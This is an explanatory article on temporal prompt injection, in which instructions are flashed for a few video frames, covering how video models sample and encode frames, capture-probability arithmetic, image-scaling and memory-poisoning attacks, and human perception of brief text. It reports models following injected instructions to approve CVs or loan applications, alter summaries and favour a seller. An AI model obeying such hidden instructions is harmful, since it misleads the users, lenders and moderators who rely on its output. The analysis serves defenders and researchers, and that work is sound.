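# Temporal prompt injection in video: instructions shown for a few frames and how video models process them

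## What temporal prompt injection is

Temporal prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that take video as input. The attacker puts a written instruction on screen for only a few frames, so briefly that a person watching will probably not read it. The attack works if the system samples one of those frames, reads the text and follows the instruction. It is a form of prompt injection, a type of attack that was named in 2022 and that developers still cannot reliably prevent.

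Someone might send a model a one-minute clip and ask for a summary. At 30 frames per second, the clip has 1,800 frames, and three consecutive frames contain text telling the model what to write. Those frames last a tenth of a second, and a viewer might notice a flicker. Software selects frames for the model, say one per second, so the model receives sixty still images instead of a moving picture. If one of the three frames is among the sixty, the model receives the text as a full still image. Otherwise, the text has no effect on the summary. With evenly spaced selections and a randomly placed insert, the text reaches the model about one time in ten.

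### Frames and video models

A video is a sequence of still pictures called frames, and the frame rate is the number of frames per second. Bureau Veritas' *Attacking AI Video Processing*, an undated guide for security testers, lists the usual rates as 24, 30 and 60. Half an hour of video at 24 frames per second contains 43,200 frames. Most are nearly identical to their neighbours, so processing software works on a selection.

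A video model is a language model that accepts video, usually as a sequence of still frames and sometimes with sound. Software extracts these frames, called sampled frames, and passes them to the model. Many video models take a fixed number of sampled frames however long the video runs. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the gaps between frames therefore grow with the length of the video, and a brief event can be missed entirely. In an example from *The Escalator Problem* (2025), taking 64 frames from a five-minute video gives one frame about every five seconds.

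*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes what typically happens to a sampled frame next. A visual encoder turns the frame into a grid of numerical codes called visual tokens. A compression step shrinks the grid, for example from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7, and a projector converts the remaining tokens into the format in which the language model receives words. The software then joins the visual tokens from all the frames and the tokens of the user's request into one sequence. With N sampled frames, P′ tokens left per frame and L tokens in the request, the sequence contains N·P′ + L tokens. The sixty stills from the one-minute clip, at 49 tokens each, produce 2,940 visual tokens, and the request adds perhaps twenty.

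Each sampled frame takes up the same amount of space in that sequence, regardless of how long its content was on screen. Text shown for 1/600 of the running time therefore takes up 1/60 of the sampled frames, ten times its share of the video, and remains available to the model for every word of the answer.

Some products convert the video to text before passing it to a language model. In the pipeline that Bureau Veritas describes, separate programs transcribe the sound, caption the frames and extract on-screen text, and a template combines the results into one written prompt. Words from a flashed frame would reach the language model as ordinary text, near the developer's instructions.

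### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text in material given to a model to process that the model treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV ordering the model to approve it, and the model complies. SQL injection is an older, similar attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely, and advises designers to limit the damage a model can do if it follows an injected instruction.

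An attacker can inject an instruction directly, by entering it into the prompt, or indirectly, by planting it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, and included an example with the text hidden in an image. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, extended it to video and audio. Injection through video is normally indirect. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, explicitly assume an attacker who can write into the media but not change the user's request, the model's weights or the prompt template.

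Developers label the parts of the stream with special markers that show whether text comes from the system's operator, the user or outside, and they train the model to rank these sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of a text's source follows its label. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then put the user's label on text written in the style of the model's own reasoning. Style outweighed the label, with the classifiers giving the text, on average, an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this kind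 of confusion about sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Those experiments used typed text, so they don't establish whether words in a picture take on a false role in the same way. Lu and colleagues probed models on images, video and audio, taking their readings after appending an answer to either the user's instruction or the injected one. In most layers, a classifier could tell with close to 100% accuracy which instruction the model was following. This shows that the model's internal state reflects which instruction it is carrying out, but not that the state also represents who gave the instruction.

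### Hiding text in time

Temporal prompt injection is prompt injection by on-screen text that appears for only a few frames of a video. The short display time conceals the text, whereas an attack through a still image can conceal it by blending it into the background. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues found that conspicuous text in a photograph made GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, produce the attacker's output in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. When they blended the text into the background, their best configuration reached 64%. Newer models show a steeper drop. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), an attack through text in still images succeeded 47% of the time against Claude-Opus-4.7 and GPT-5.5 at full contrast, and never when the text nearly matched the page colour.

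In a still image, hiding text from people tends to hide it from the model too. Brief text in a video can avoid this problem, at least in principle, because it can be easy to miss during playback yet legible to anyone who pauses on the right frame. However, the attacker cannot be sure that the system will sample that frame.

Most published tests of prompt injection in video don't use brief text. Lu and colleagues inserted three-second clips, and *FCMBench-Video* (Cui, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used two-second ones. At 30 frames per second, those clips last 90 and 60 frames, long enough for an attentive viewer to read at least a short message. Such tests are evidence about how models respond to an instruction they have received, but only weak evidence about whether the instruction could reach them without a viewer noticing.

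### The chain from file to harm

For a brief instruction to do harm, five things have to hold:

1. The text is in the file that the system processes.
2. At least one sampled frame contains it.
3. The model reads it.
4. The model follows it.
5. No person notices.

The attack fails if any one step fails. A platform that re-encodes uploads at a lower frame rate may discard the frames containing the instructions before a model receives the video. Sampling may skip those frames, and token compression can make small text unreadable. A model that does read the text may ignore it, or mention it in the summary as something odd that appeared on screen, which is what the user would want.

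Experimenters often measure reading and following together. Hong and colleagues tested an undefended open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on videos with inserted text, and it followed the instruction at least partly in 18.7% of cases. The 3-billion-parameter version did so in 29.0%. These figures count cases where the model couldn't read the text as cases where it didn't follow the instruction. Papers usually report such results as an attack success rate. When the text certainly reached the model, this is the same as a following rate, which is the share of runs in which the model acts on an injected instruction it has received.

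Multiplying 18.7% by the one-in-ten chance that the three-frame insert gets sampled gives a little under 2%, without accounting for whether a person would notice the text. This is only a rough illustration, because the inserted text in the experiment filled a whole clip and probably reached the model in several frames, and a different model or sampler would change both factors. Still, it shows why a high following rate alone is weak evidence of risk from brief text. Keeping the text up longer makes it more likely to appear in a sampled frame, but also makes it more likely that someone sees it.

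### Two mismatches between viewer and model

Because of sampling, a model and a human reviewer can see different content in the same file. The model may receive text that people miss, which makes injection possible. It may also never receive content that people can plainly see, in which case it fails to mention that content because it lacks the information, not because anyone instructed it to.

In an example from Cao and colleagues, a model samples 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video that runs at 30 frames per second and has 3,600 frames in total. The samples are roughly eight seconds apart, so a four-second violent scene can fall entirely between two of them. The researchers excluded single-frame flashes from their study because their argument depends on material that no viewer could overlook. The models they tested also tended to leave out harmful footage that sat in a corner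 of every frame, so sampling does not fully explain omission.

The two problems call for partly opposite defenses. Sampling more frames shortens the gaps in which the model misses visible content, but it also raises the chance that the model processes a brief instruction.

Like a flashed frame, some other attacks give a model an instruction that its user misses, even though both are nominally shown the same thing. Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them, and Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an image that looked harmless at full size but contained an instruction after shrinking. In a demonstration on the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, the attack extracted data from the user's calendar. The user had no preview of the shrunken image, and the test setup approved every tool call without asking. *Devil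 in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied smart glasses, using text in the physical surroundings that the wearer overlooks or can't understand, such as faint fluorescent lettering or a foreign language.

### Injection and jailbreaking

A user can also use text in a video to get something the model is supposed to refuse, which is jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objected to using the two terms interchangeably in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself.

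The dataset in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) is a clear case of jailbreaking through video. It covers 13 categories of content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the harmful request appears as text inside the generated videos. The person who supplies such a video also wants the answer, whereas in injection the victim is the person who asks for a summary of the video.

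The distinction is less clear when the attacker uploads the video. Cui and colleagues based their test on remote credit review, where applicants film their documents with a phone. Their injected clip shows a written instruction to disregard the documents and approve the application, filmed in the same handheld style. Although the applicant is a user of the lender's app in the ordinary sense, this is injection because the lender wrote the prompt and relies on the verdict. Usage varies, however. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt.

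### Where the difference matters

Summarization is the simplest setting. Cao and colleagues describe people who skim a video and rely on the generated summary for anything they missed, which leaves them poorly placed to notice if an attacker has manipulated it. In moderation, a model may approve an upload that no employee ever watches. A forbidden clip could get through because it contains a hidden instruction to approve it, or because the scene that viewers would see falls between the frames the model samples. In search, the attacker is further removed from the victim. Lu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds an image to a web page to manipulate a model's web search, and a video in the search results could be used the same way.

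Prompt injection can do the most harm in agents, which act through other software after watching or reading something. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker who can inject text can use every tool the model can use. The effect may also outlast the video. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a seller's image on a test web page, with text asking it to remember a preference for that seller. In a new session that carried over only the agent's memory, it chose the seller's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. The test used a still image in plain view, but a sampled video frame reaches a model in much the same form, and someone checking the later session would not find the frame there.

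## How video is reduced to frames, and what that implies for brief text

Vendor documentation and some arithmetic are enough to estimate how often brief text appears in a sampled frame. They set only rough limits on whether a model can read that text, and they can't be used to predict whether the model will follow it or whether a viewer will notice it.

### Decoding and re-encoding

Most video formats store a complete picture every so often and record only the changes in between, so a one-minute clip with 1,800 frames contains fewer than 1,800 complete pictures. A program called a decoder rebuilds the individual frames, including any frame that shows text for a thirtieth of a second, so decoding by itself doesn't remove brief text.

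Re-encoding can remove brief text before a model samples the video. Many platforms convert uploads to a standard resolution, frame rate and file size. Suppose a platform reduces 30 frames per second to 15 by dropping every second frame. Text in a single frame then has a one-in-two chance of vanishing, but if it survives, it stays on screen for twice as long. Text in three consecutive frames ends up in one frame or two. On average, the text takes up the same share of the video as before, so later sampling is no less likely to catch it, though the outcome is less predictable. Other conversions make the text harder to read. Blending neighbouring frames leaves only a faint overlay, and heavy compression can make small letters illegible.

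A defender therefore has to know which copy of the file the model receives. Developers can give Google's Gemini models a link to a public YouTube video instead of uploading a file, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*. The frames then presumably come from a copy that YouTube has re-encoded. A full-rate scan, which automatically checks every frame in a file rather than only the sampled ones, is reliable only for the copy it runs on.

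### Ways of choosing frames

Next, software picks the frames, and the simplest methods do this without analysing the content. Some take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, often 8, 16 or 32. Others take frames at a fixed rate, such as one per second, so the sampling interval (the time between neighbouring sampled frames) doesn't grow with the length of the video.

Developers also combine a sampling rate with a cap on the number of frames. An example request from Modular, a company that makes software for running models, sets a rate of one frame per second and a maximum of 64 frames. A one-minute clip stays under that cap, but a ten-minute video would need 600 frames. If the software spreads its 64 frames evenly across the longer video, they are more than nine seconds apart.

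For most of the benchmarks in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, Google sampled one frame per second and then thinned the frames evenly to at most 256. The interval between frames therefore exceeds one second in videos longer than 4 minutes 16 seconds, and reaches about 14 seconds in an hour-long video. For long videos, those benchmark scores are based on much sparser sampling than developers get by default.

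More elaborate methods take the content into account. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, distinguish two of them from even spacing:

- **Selection by similarity.** The software takes a dense set of frames, computes a list of numbers summarizing each one, and removes frames that closely resemble their neighbours. A frame of text that looks unlike the footage around it will tend to survive, provided it was in the dense set to begin with.
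- **Selection by relevance to the question.** The software again starts from a dense set. A small vision-language model such as CLIP or BLIP scores each frame for how well it matches the user's question, and the N frames with the highest scores go to the video model. Some versions rank by relevance alone, while others add a term that spreads the chosen frames across the video.

With either method, a frame showing the brief text must be in the dense set and then be selected from it. When frames are selected by relevance, the same file can yield different frames for different questions. Research has shown that an attacker can manipulate this question-guided selection.

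In late October 2026, every Gemini model, including Gemini 4, still sampled one frame per second by default. Cao and colleagues describe question-guided frame selection as the standard in recent video models. That may be true of research systems, but Gemini is one of the largest commercial services and doesn't select frames this way by default.

### What Google and OpenAI document

In Google's default mode, called static processing, software extracts one frame per second and places all the frames in the model's context, the material it can use for a single request. Developers can change the rate, and Google's code examples include five frames per second and one frame every two seconds. Google suggests low rates for mostly still video, such as lectures, and higher rates for fast motion. It warns that the default can miss details when scenes change quickly.

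The guide recommends static processing when every frame matters, but at the default sampling rate that mode samples only one frame in thirty from an ordinary 30-frames-per-second video. Anyone who needs every frame also has to raise the sampling rate.

Sampling more frames per second uses up the context quickly. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 70 tokens per video frame and 25 tokens per second of sound for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. At ten frames per second, video uses 725 tokens per second, so a one-million-token context would hold about 23 minutes, compared with roughly three hours at one frame per second. Passing on all 30 frames per second would reduce that to less than eight minutes.

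An outside measurement is consistent with the documented rate of one frame per second. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution, or about 106 and 311 tokens per second. One frame per second plus sound should use 95 and 305, before counting timestamps. The totals don't show which frame within each second the software takes, and Google's guide doesn't specify it.

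OpenAI leaves frame selection to developers. Its specification page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, lists text and images as supported inputs and video as unsupported. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also take text and images, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). To analyse a video, a developer has to extract still frames and send them as images, as in OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* (2025). OpenAI's guide to image inputs gives a limit of 1,500 images per request, enough for 25 minutes of video at one frame per second.

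The capture probability for these models therefore depends on the application. Two products built on the same model can use different intervals, and someone assessing either product has to ask its developer which interval it uses. Sample code probably influences the choice. Durner observed in *GPT-4o multimodality cookbook* that OpenAI's code for the older GPT-4o took one frame every two seconds, and anyone who copied it unchanged got the same interval.

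Google seems to have used still images when it compared Gemini with rival models on long videos. PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, reports that Google ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 at an image resolution of 768 × 768 pixels. Google chose these settings for one benchmark, and an application built on Claude could use others.

### The capture probability

The capture probability is the chance that at least one sampled frame contains the brief text. Let d be the time the text stays on screen and Δ the sampling interval, both in seconds. Assume the sampler starts at a random point within the first interval, so every alignment between the text and the sampling points is equally likely.

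From the moment the text appears, the wait until the next sampling point is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and Δ. The software captures the text if that wait is shorter than d. When d is smaller than Δ, this happens with probability d/Δ. When d is at least as large as Δ, the text can't fit between two sampling points and capture is certain. Together, the two cases give

P(capture) = min(1, d/Δ).

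For text in three frames of a video at 30 frames per second, d is 0.1 seconds. The results for a one-minute and a ten-minute video are:

| Sampling scheme | Interval, 1 minute | Capture probability | Interval, 10 minutes | Capture probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 even frames | 7.5 s | 1.3% | 75 s | 0.13% |
| 16 even frames | 3.75 s | 2.7% | 37.5 s | 0.27% |
| 32 even frames | 1.9 s | 5.3% | 18.8 s | 0.53% |
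| 1 per second, at most 64 | 1 s | 10% | 9.4 s | 1.1% |
| 1 per second | 1 s | 10% | 1 s | 10% |
| 5 per second | 0.2 s | 50% | 0.2 s | 50% |
| 10 per second | 0.1 s | 100% | 0.1 s | 100% |

Counting frames gives the same answers. At one frame per second, the software takes one of every 30 frames, and three of the 30 possible choices contain the text. At ten per second, it takes every third frame, so it should always catch one of the three. In practice it could still miss the text, because some files have an uneven frame rate and samplers round to the nearest frame, which could occasionally make a gap slightly wider than three frames.

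A longer video makes brief text less likely to be sampled only if the number of sampled frames is fixed or capped. At a fixed sampling rate with no cap, a single insert is as likely to be sampled in a three-hour recording as in a one-minute clip.

The formula also applies to material that viewers can plainly see. In the earlier example, a four-second scene in a two-minute video sampled at 16 frames has a 53% chance of reaching the model if its position is random.

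### Fixed sampling points

The 10% figure assumes that sampling starts at a random point. If the software always takes its first frame at the same offset, it selects the same frames every time it processes the same file, so the probability of capturing the text in that file is either 1 or 0. The 10% is then the share of possible text positions that the sampler would catch. It's a sensible estimate for someone who doesn't know the sampling points, but it doesn't describe variation between runs.

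When a system samples frames at fixed points, running the same file a hundred times can show how consistently the model responds, but it tests only once whether the sampler captures the brief text. To measure how often the sampler captures such text, a tester has to use many files and vary when harmless marker text appears in them.

Whether the sampling points are fixed or random also affects how harm spreads. Suppose a thousand people ask a service to summarize the same video, and random sampling has a one in ten chance of catching the injected text. With fixed sampling points, the model receives the text in all thousand requests or in none. If the service picks a new random starting point each time, the model receives it in about a hundred.

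Randomizing the sampling points prevents an attacker from relying on knowing them, but it also gives any text that stays in circulation repeated chances of being captured. If each run has a 10% chance of capturing the text, the probability that at least one of ten independent runs captures it is about 65%. Fixed points aren't necessarily secret, since researchers inferred those of a commercial service from the outside in 2017. If an attacker knows the points, the risk can exceed d/Δ.

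Two systems that process the same upload may sample different frames. A moderation model might receive 16 frames of a clip, while a summarizer receives 60. The moderation model can then approve the video without receiving the one frame that contains the text, and the summarizer may receive that frame. Moderation is sure to cover the summarizer's input only if it checks the frames the summarizer will receive, or every frame in the file.

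### What remains of a captured frame

Software usually shrinks each selected frame, and the model's visual encoder then divides it into small squares called patches, which become visual tokens. Text in a selected frame can still become unreadable at this stage.

OpenAI's recent models split images into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps a frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels at its original size, which takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches. OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens per patch, or 2,448 tokens for the frame. The low-detail setting shrinks the frame to 512 × 288 pixels so that it fits within 512 × 512. The smaller frame takes 144 patches and 173 tokens, and letters 40 pixels high shrink to less than 11 pixels. At the listed price of $10 per million input tokens, sixty frames cost about $1.47 at full size and $0.10 at low detail. A developer who processes many videos therefore has a clear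 reason to choose the smaller frames, and may unintentionally make brief text harder for the model to read.

By default, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a video frame, one-sixteenth as many. Each of those 70 tokens covers an area about 170 pixels square in a 1920 × 1080 frame. The low and medium settings both use 70 tokens per video frame. The high setting uses 280, which Google considers necessary only for dense text or small details. *Video understanding* lists slightly different numbers, 66 and 258, which probably date from earlier models. A reply in a Google developer forum thread, *Best practices for video pre-processing (resolution) with media_resolution parameter in Gemini 3.0*, confirms that the system shrinks high-definition frames to fit the 70 tokens, and suggests that developers upload smaller video to save bandwidth.

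A picture can therefore be legible to Gemini as a photograph but illegible as a video frame. Success rates for injections in still images, such as those in the previous section, may not apply to video, even for the same model and text. Finding the limit of legibility requires a reading test at the resolution the system uses. Token counts alone aren't enough, because a token can encode much more than the average colour of its area.

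Results can also change while the documented settings stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised developers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. A test run during those three days could have underestimated how well the models read on-screen text.

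Some models then merge tokens. Merging within a frame combines neighbouring tokens, as in the reduction from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 described earlier, where four become one. Large lettering may stay legible after this when fine print doesn't. Models can also merge tokens between frames. If an encoder processes sampled frames in pairs, text in one frame shares its tokens with whatever the other shows in the same place, which could make the text harder to read. If the software merges only tokens that closely resemble each other, a frame of text in the middle of ordinary footage has few close matches and should stay mostly intact. Without knowing the merging rule, an outsider can't tell whether this step makes brief text easier or harder to read.

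### Timestamps, the prompt and the weight of one frame

In static processing, Gemini's software adds a timestamp every second, so the model receives the time of each captured frame but not how long its contents were on screen. If the frame at 00:23 contains text and the frames at 00:22 and 00:24 don't, the input shows only that the text was on screen for less than two seconds. A flash lasting a tenth of a second and a caption lasting a second and a half can produce the same input.

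OpenAI's models get even less information, because they don't process image metadata. They get a frame's timestamp only if the developer writes it into the prompt. In both cases, the model can't tell from the frames alone that text was suspiciously brief. Software that still has the full video can measure how long the text was on screen, and could pass that on.

Finally, the software joins the visual tokens with the user's request. Google advises developers to put the written request after the video, so any text in the frames comes before the request. The documentation doesn't cover whether this order affects how likely a model is to follow an injected instruction.

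In the one-minute example, a captured frame gave the text ten times its share of the running time, and the same calculation works for any sampling interval. In a video of T seconds sampled every Δ seconds, one frame makes up Δ/T of the sampled frames, while text shown for d seconds makes up d/T of the running time. One captured frame therefore overweights the text by a factor of Δ/d. For the three-frame insert, this factor is 10 at one frame per second and 37.5 with 16 evenly spaced frames.

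Text shown for less than the sampling interval is either missed or overrepresented in the sampled frames. At one frame per second, text shown for a tenth of a second is absent from nine requests in ten, and the tenth contains it at ten times its share of the video. Because this overrepresentation is the inverse of the capture probability, the text's share of the sampled frames equals its share of the video when averaged over all starting points. Sparser sampling captures the text less often but gives it more weight when it is captured.

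The overweight ratio measures how much space a frame takes up in the input, not how much it influences the model. One frame in sixty is still less than 2% of the visual input, and a sentence in the user's own request takes up even less. If an instruction in that frame succeeds, it's because the model treats it as an instruction, and the ratio can't predict how often that happens.

### Adaptive sampling

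Adaptive sampling means choosing which frames to load, and at what rate, based on the question. In the research systems described above, a separate program usually makes that choice before the video model starts. In Gemini's agentic mode, the model makes the choice itself while working on the answer.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced the mode on September 1 for three of Google's smaller models. Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, included it when it became generally available on October 13, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Developers have to switch it on. Google also announced plans to bring it to the Gemini app and to YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature, where viewers ask questions about the video they are watching.

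The model usually starts with the transcript, then calls an internal tool to load part of the video as frames, sound or more transcript. After processing the result, it either calls the tool again or answers. It can reload a stretch at a higher frame rate, which Doshi and Lučić present as a way to find split-second changes that are easy to miss at one frame per second. It can also change the resolution of the frames, so whether brief text is captured and whether it is legible may both vary within a single request.

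On average, agentic mode loads much less of a long video than static processing does. PPC Land reports that in Google's test on 1H-VideoQA, a benchmark of long videos, agentic mode reduced the tokens per question from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. Even if all 47,700 tokens had gone to frames at 70 tokens each, they would have covered only about 680 frames, whereas static processing loads 3,600 for an hour of video. Most seconds of the video therefore probably never reached the model as frames.

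The simple formula no longer applies to the whole video, because Δ varies from one part to another. Capture now depends on whether the model loads the moment when the text appears, and at what rate. As an approximation,

P(capture) = Σ qᵢ · min(1, d/Δᵢ),

where qᵢ is the probability that the model loads that moment at interval Δᵢ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model loads the relevant stretch at ten frames per second for one question in five, and otherwise never loads it as pictures. A three-frame insert would then have a capture probability of 20%, double that of static processing. If the model loaded the stretch for only one question in twenty, the probability would be 5%, half that of static processing. So agentic mode could make brief text more or less likely to reach a model, depending on what users ask.

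Loading only a short stretch of a clip also changes the weight of the text. Ten seconds sampled at ten frames per second gives 100 frames. If one of them shows the text, the text's share of the frames matches its share of those ten seconds. But if the ten seconds come from a one-minute clip and the model loads no other frames, the text's share of the frames is about six times its share of the full clip.

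Google hasn't published the values needed for this formula. Its documentation doesn't specify which rates the model uses, how often it skips the frames altogether, or how much these choices vary when someone repeats the same question. It also doesn't specify whether text in one loaded segment can influence what the model loads next. That seems possible, since the same model processes the frames and selects what to load, but it would need to be tested.

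Agentic mode is also harder to audit. Its responses include an entry for each time the model loads material, so a developer can confirm that the mode was active. But in Google's published sample responses, these entries don't give the time range or frame rate, so a defender couldn't use them to work out which frames the model received. A developer also can't set the frame rate or restrict the model to part of the video, because both settings work only in static mode.

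In September 2026, Google's guide recommended that developers start with agentic mode as a general rule. By late October, it recommended static processing for clips under five minutes and for broad summaries, and agentic mode for longer videos and specific questions. If a developer follows the newer advice, the 10% estimate still applies to a summary of the one-minute clip, but not to a question about one moment in a two-hour lecture.

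## What human viewers notice in text shown for a fraction of a second

The three-frame insert in the one-minute clip stays on screen for 100 milliseconds. Most evidence on whether a viewer would miss it comes from psychology laboratories.

Noticing can mean seeing that something flickered, recognising what a picture showed, or reading a sentence. Reading takes far longer than the other two. But a viewer who sees only a flicker can pause and go back, so viewers can still discover text that was shown too briefly to read.

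### Recognising a picture

Kousa and Wyble (2026), in *Conceptual Relatedness Fails as a Search Template Under High-Speed Presentation*, note that people can clearly perceive a picture shown for only a few milliseconds if nothing follows it. A second picture in the same place interferes with the first, an effect psychologists call masking. In a video, the frames before and after brief text act as masks.

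Psychologists use rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which pictures replace one another in the same spot without a gap, to measure what people take in despite masking. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed 32 people sequences of six unfamiliar photographs, each lasting 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds. Participants decided whether a sequence had included a picture that fitted a short description, such as a traffic jam. Half got the description before the sequence and half afterwards. A second experiment, with 32 other people, used twelve photographs per sequence.

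The researchers scored detection with a measure that corrects for a habit of answering yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and pure guessing gives zero. Averaged over the four durations, d′ was 1.33 with six pictures and 1.06 with twelve. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that means about 75% and 70% correct. Accuracy fell as the pictures got shorter but stayed above chance even at 13 milliseconds, where the published statistics work out to roughly 59% to 71% correct, against 50% for guessing. Getting the description in advance didn't help at that speed in the six-picture experiment.

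The result is controversial because it seems to conflict with an influential view that conscious recognition requires signals to travel up through the visual areas and back down, which probably takes at least 50 milliseconds. Critics suspected that the photographs were weak masks. A patch of sky has few edges, so the part of the previous photograph it replaces may linger in the visual system for another 200 to 300 milliseconds.

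Other psychologists reran the six-picture task with four kinds of mask and 16 people per mask. They replicated the finding at 13 milliseconds when the masks were photographs. Performance was indistinguishable from chance at 13 milliseconds with overlapping coloured squares and at 27 milliseconds with dense coloured lines. At 53 milliseconds, people detected pictures reliably with every mask.

Masks made of coloured lines test the brain's speed better than photographs do, since they come closer to cutting off processing when the picture disappears, but photographs are more comparable to video because ordinary footage also contains sky and blank walls. Thirteen milliseconds is shorter than a single frame at any common frame rate. One frame lasts about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames per second, 33 at 30 and 17 at 60. At the two lower rates, a single frame falls between 27 milliseconds, where success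 depended on the mask, and 53, where it didn't. The 50-millisecond estimate that researchers used in 2017 to test commercial services is near the top of that range.

These experiments probably overestimate what an ordinary viewer would notice. The participants knew that a target might appear, watched for about a second at most and answered immediately, whereas someone watching a ten-minute video isn't looking for hidden text. But the flicker may be easier to notice in continuous footage, where a frame of text interrupts a series of nearly identical frames, than in the laboratory sequences, where every picture was new.

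### Reading a sentence

Potter and colleagues review experiments on masked words, in which a word appears for 25 to 60 milliseconds before a second word replaces it. One video frame at 24 or 30 frames per second falls within that range. Participants respond to the second word, and they respond faster if the first was the same or related, even when they can't consciously identify the first. They were concentrating on the second word, though, and might have identified the first more easily if they had been looking for it.

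With full attention, people can read single words quickly. Potter and Judith Kroll found that people easily read 12 words per second but remember them poorly afterwards, according to the Vision Sciences Society's *2014 Davida Teller Award* (2014), a notice about Potter's career. That is 83 milliseconds per word, or two frames at 24 frames per second.

An inserted frame shows all its words at once, and viewers have to move their eyes across the text to read it. Eyes settle on a new spot only three or four times a second, so a 100-millisecond insert will usually be gone before the viewer's eyes have moved. The viewer could pick up a word or two near the point they were looking at, but probably not a full sentence.

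People's later reports of what they read can also understate what they processed. Brain recordings indicate that people sometimes process the meaning of a word in a rapid sequence but can't report it a second or two later. This failure to report may be enough for an attacker, since a reviewer would be unable to flag the word.

Professional subtitling standards indicate roughly how long viewers need to read text comfortably. Netflix's *Timed Text Style Guide* requires each subtitle to stay on screen for between five-sixths of a second and seven seconds. Paramount's *Timed Text Requirements* set a minimum of 20 frames and a maximum reading speed of 18 characters per second. The table converts the laboratory times and Netflix's minimum into frames.

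| Display time | Frames at 24 per second | At 30 | At 60 | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ms | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Detect some pictures among photographs, but not with stronger masks |
| 27 ms | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Detect pictures with most masks, but not with dense lines |
| 53 ms | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Detect pictures with every mask in the replication |
| 83 ms | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | Read one word at 12 words per second |
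| 833 ms | 20 | 25 | 50 | Read a very short subtitle comfortably |

The three-frame insert lasts about an eighth of Netflix's minimum. At Paramount's maximum reading speed, a viewer could read fewer than two characters in that time, and a 60-character sentence would take 3.3 seconds, or 100 frames at 30 per second. At the same speed, a viewer could read 36 characters during the two-second clips in published injection tests and 54 during the three-second clips.

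These standards are set for comfort, since subtitle viewers are also following the picture, and attentive people can read faster. Twelve words per second is about 72 characters per second, assuming an average of six characters per word including the space. That is four times Paramount's limit. Text that breaks every subtitling rule may therefore still be legible to somebody who expects it.

Netflix also requires a gap of at least two frames between subtitles, at any frame rate. This presumably helps viewers notice that the text has changed, even though the gap lasts a small fraction of the time they need to read a line.

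### The RATS advertisement

One example from outside the laboratory is a 30-second television advertisement that the Republican National Committee paid for during the 2000 US presidential campaign. It attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan. Fragments of the phrase "bureaucrats decide" moved around the screen, and in one frame the letters "RATS" appeared alone. They lasted a thirtieth of a second but were white and larger than any other word in the advertisement, according to News On 6 (2000), an Oklahoma television station.

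According to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000), the ad ran 4,400 times in 33 cities over about two weeks before the word "rats" became national news. A Democrat in Seattle tipped off the Gore campaign, whose aides went through the ad frame by frame, found the word and gave a slowed-down copy to the *New York Times*. Fox News had briefly mentioned the word on air two weeks earlier, according to Salon (2000).

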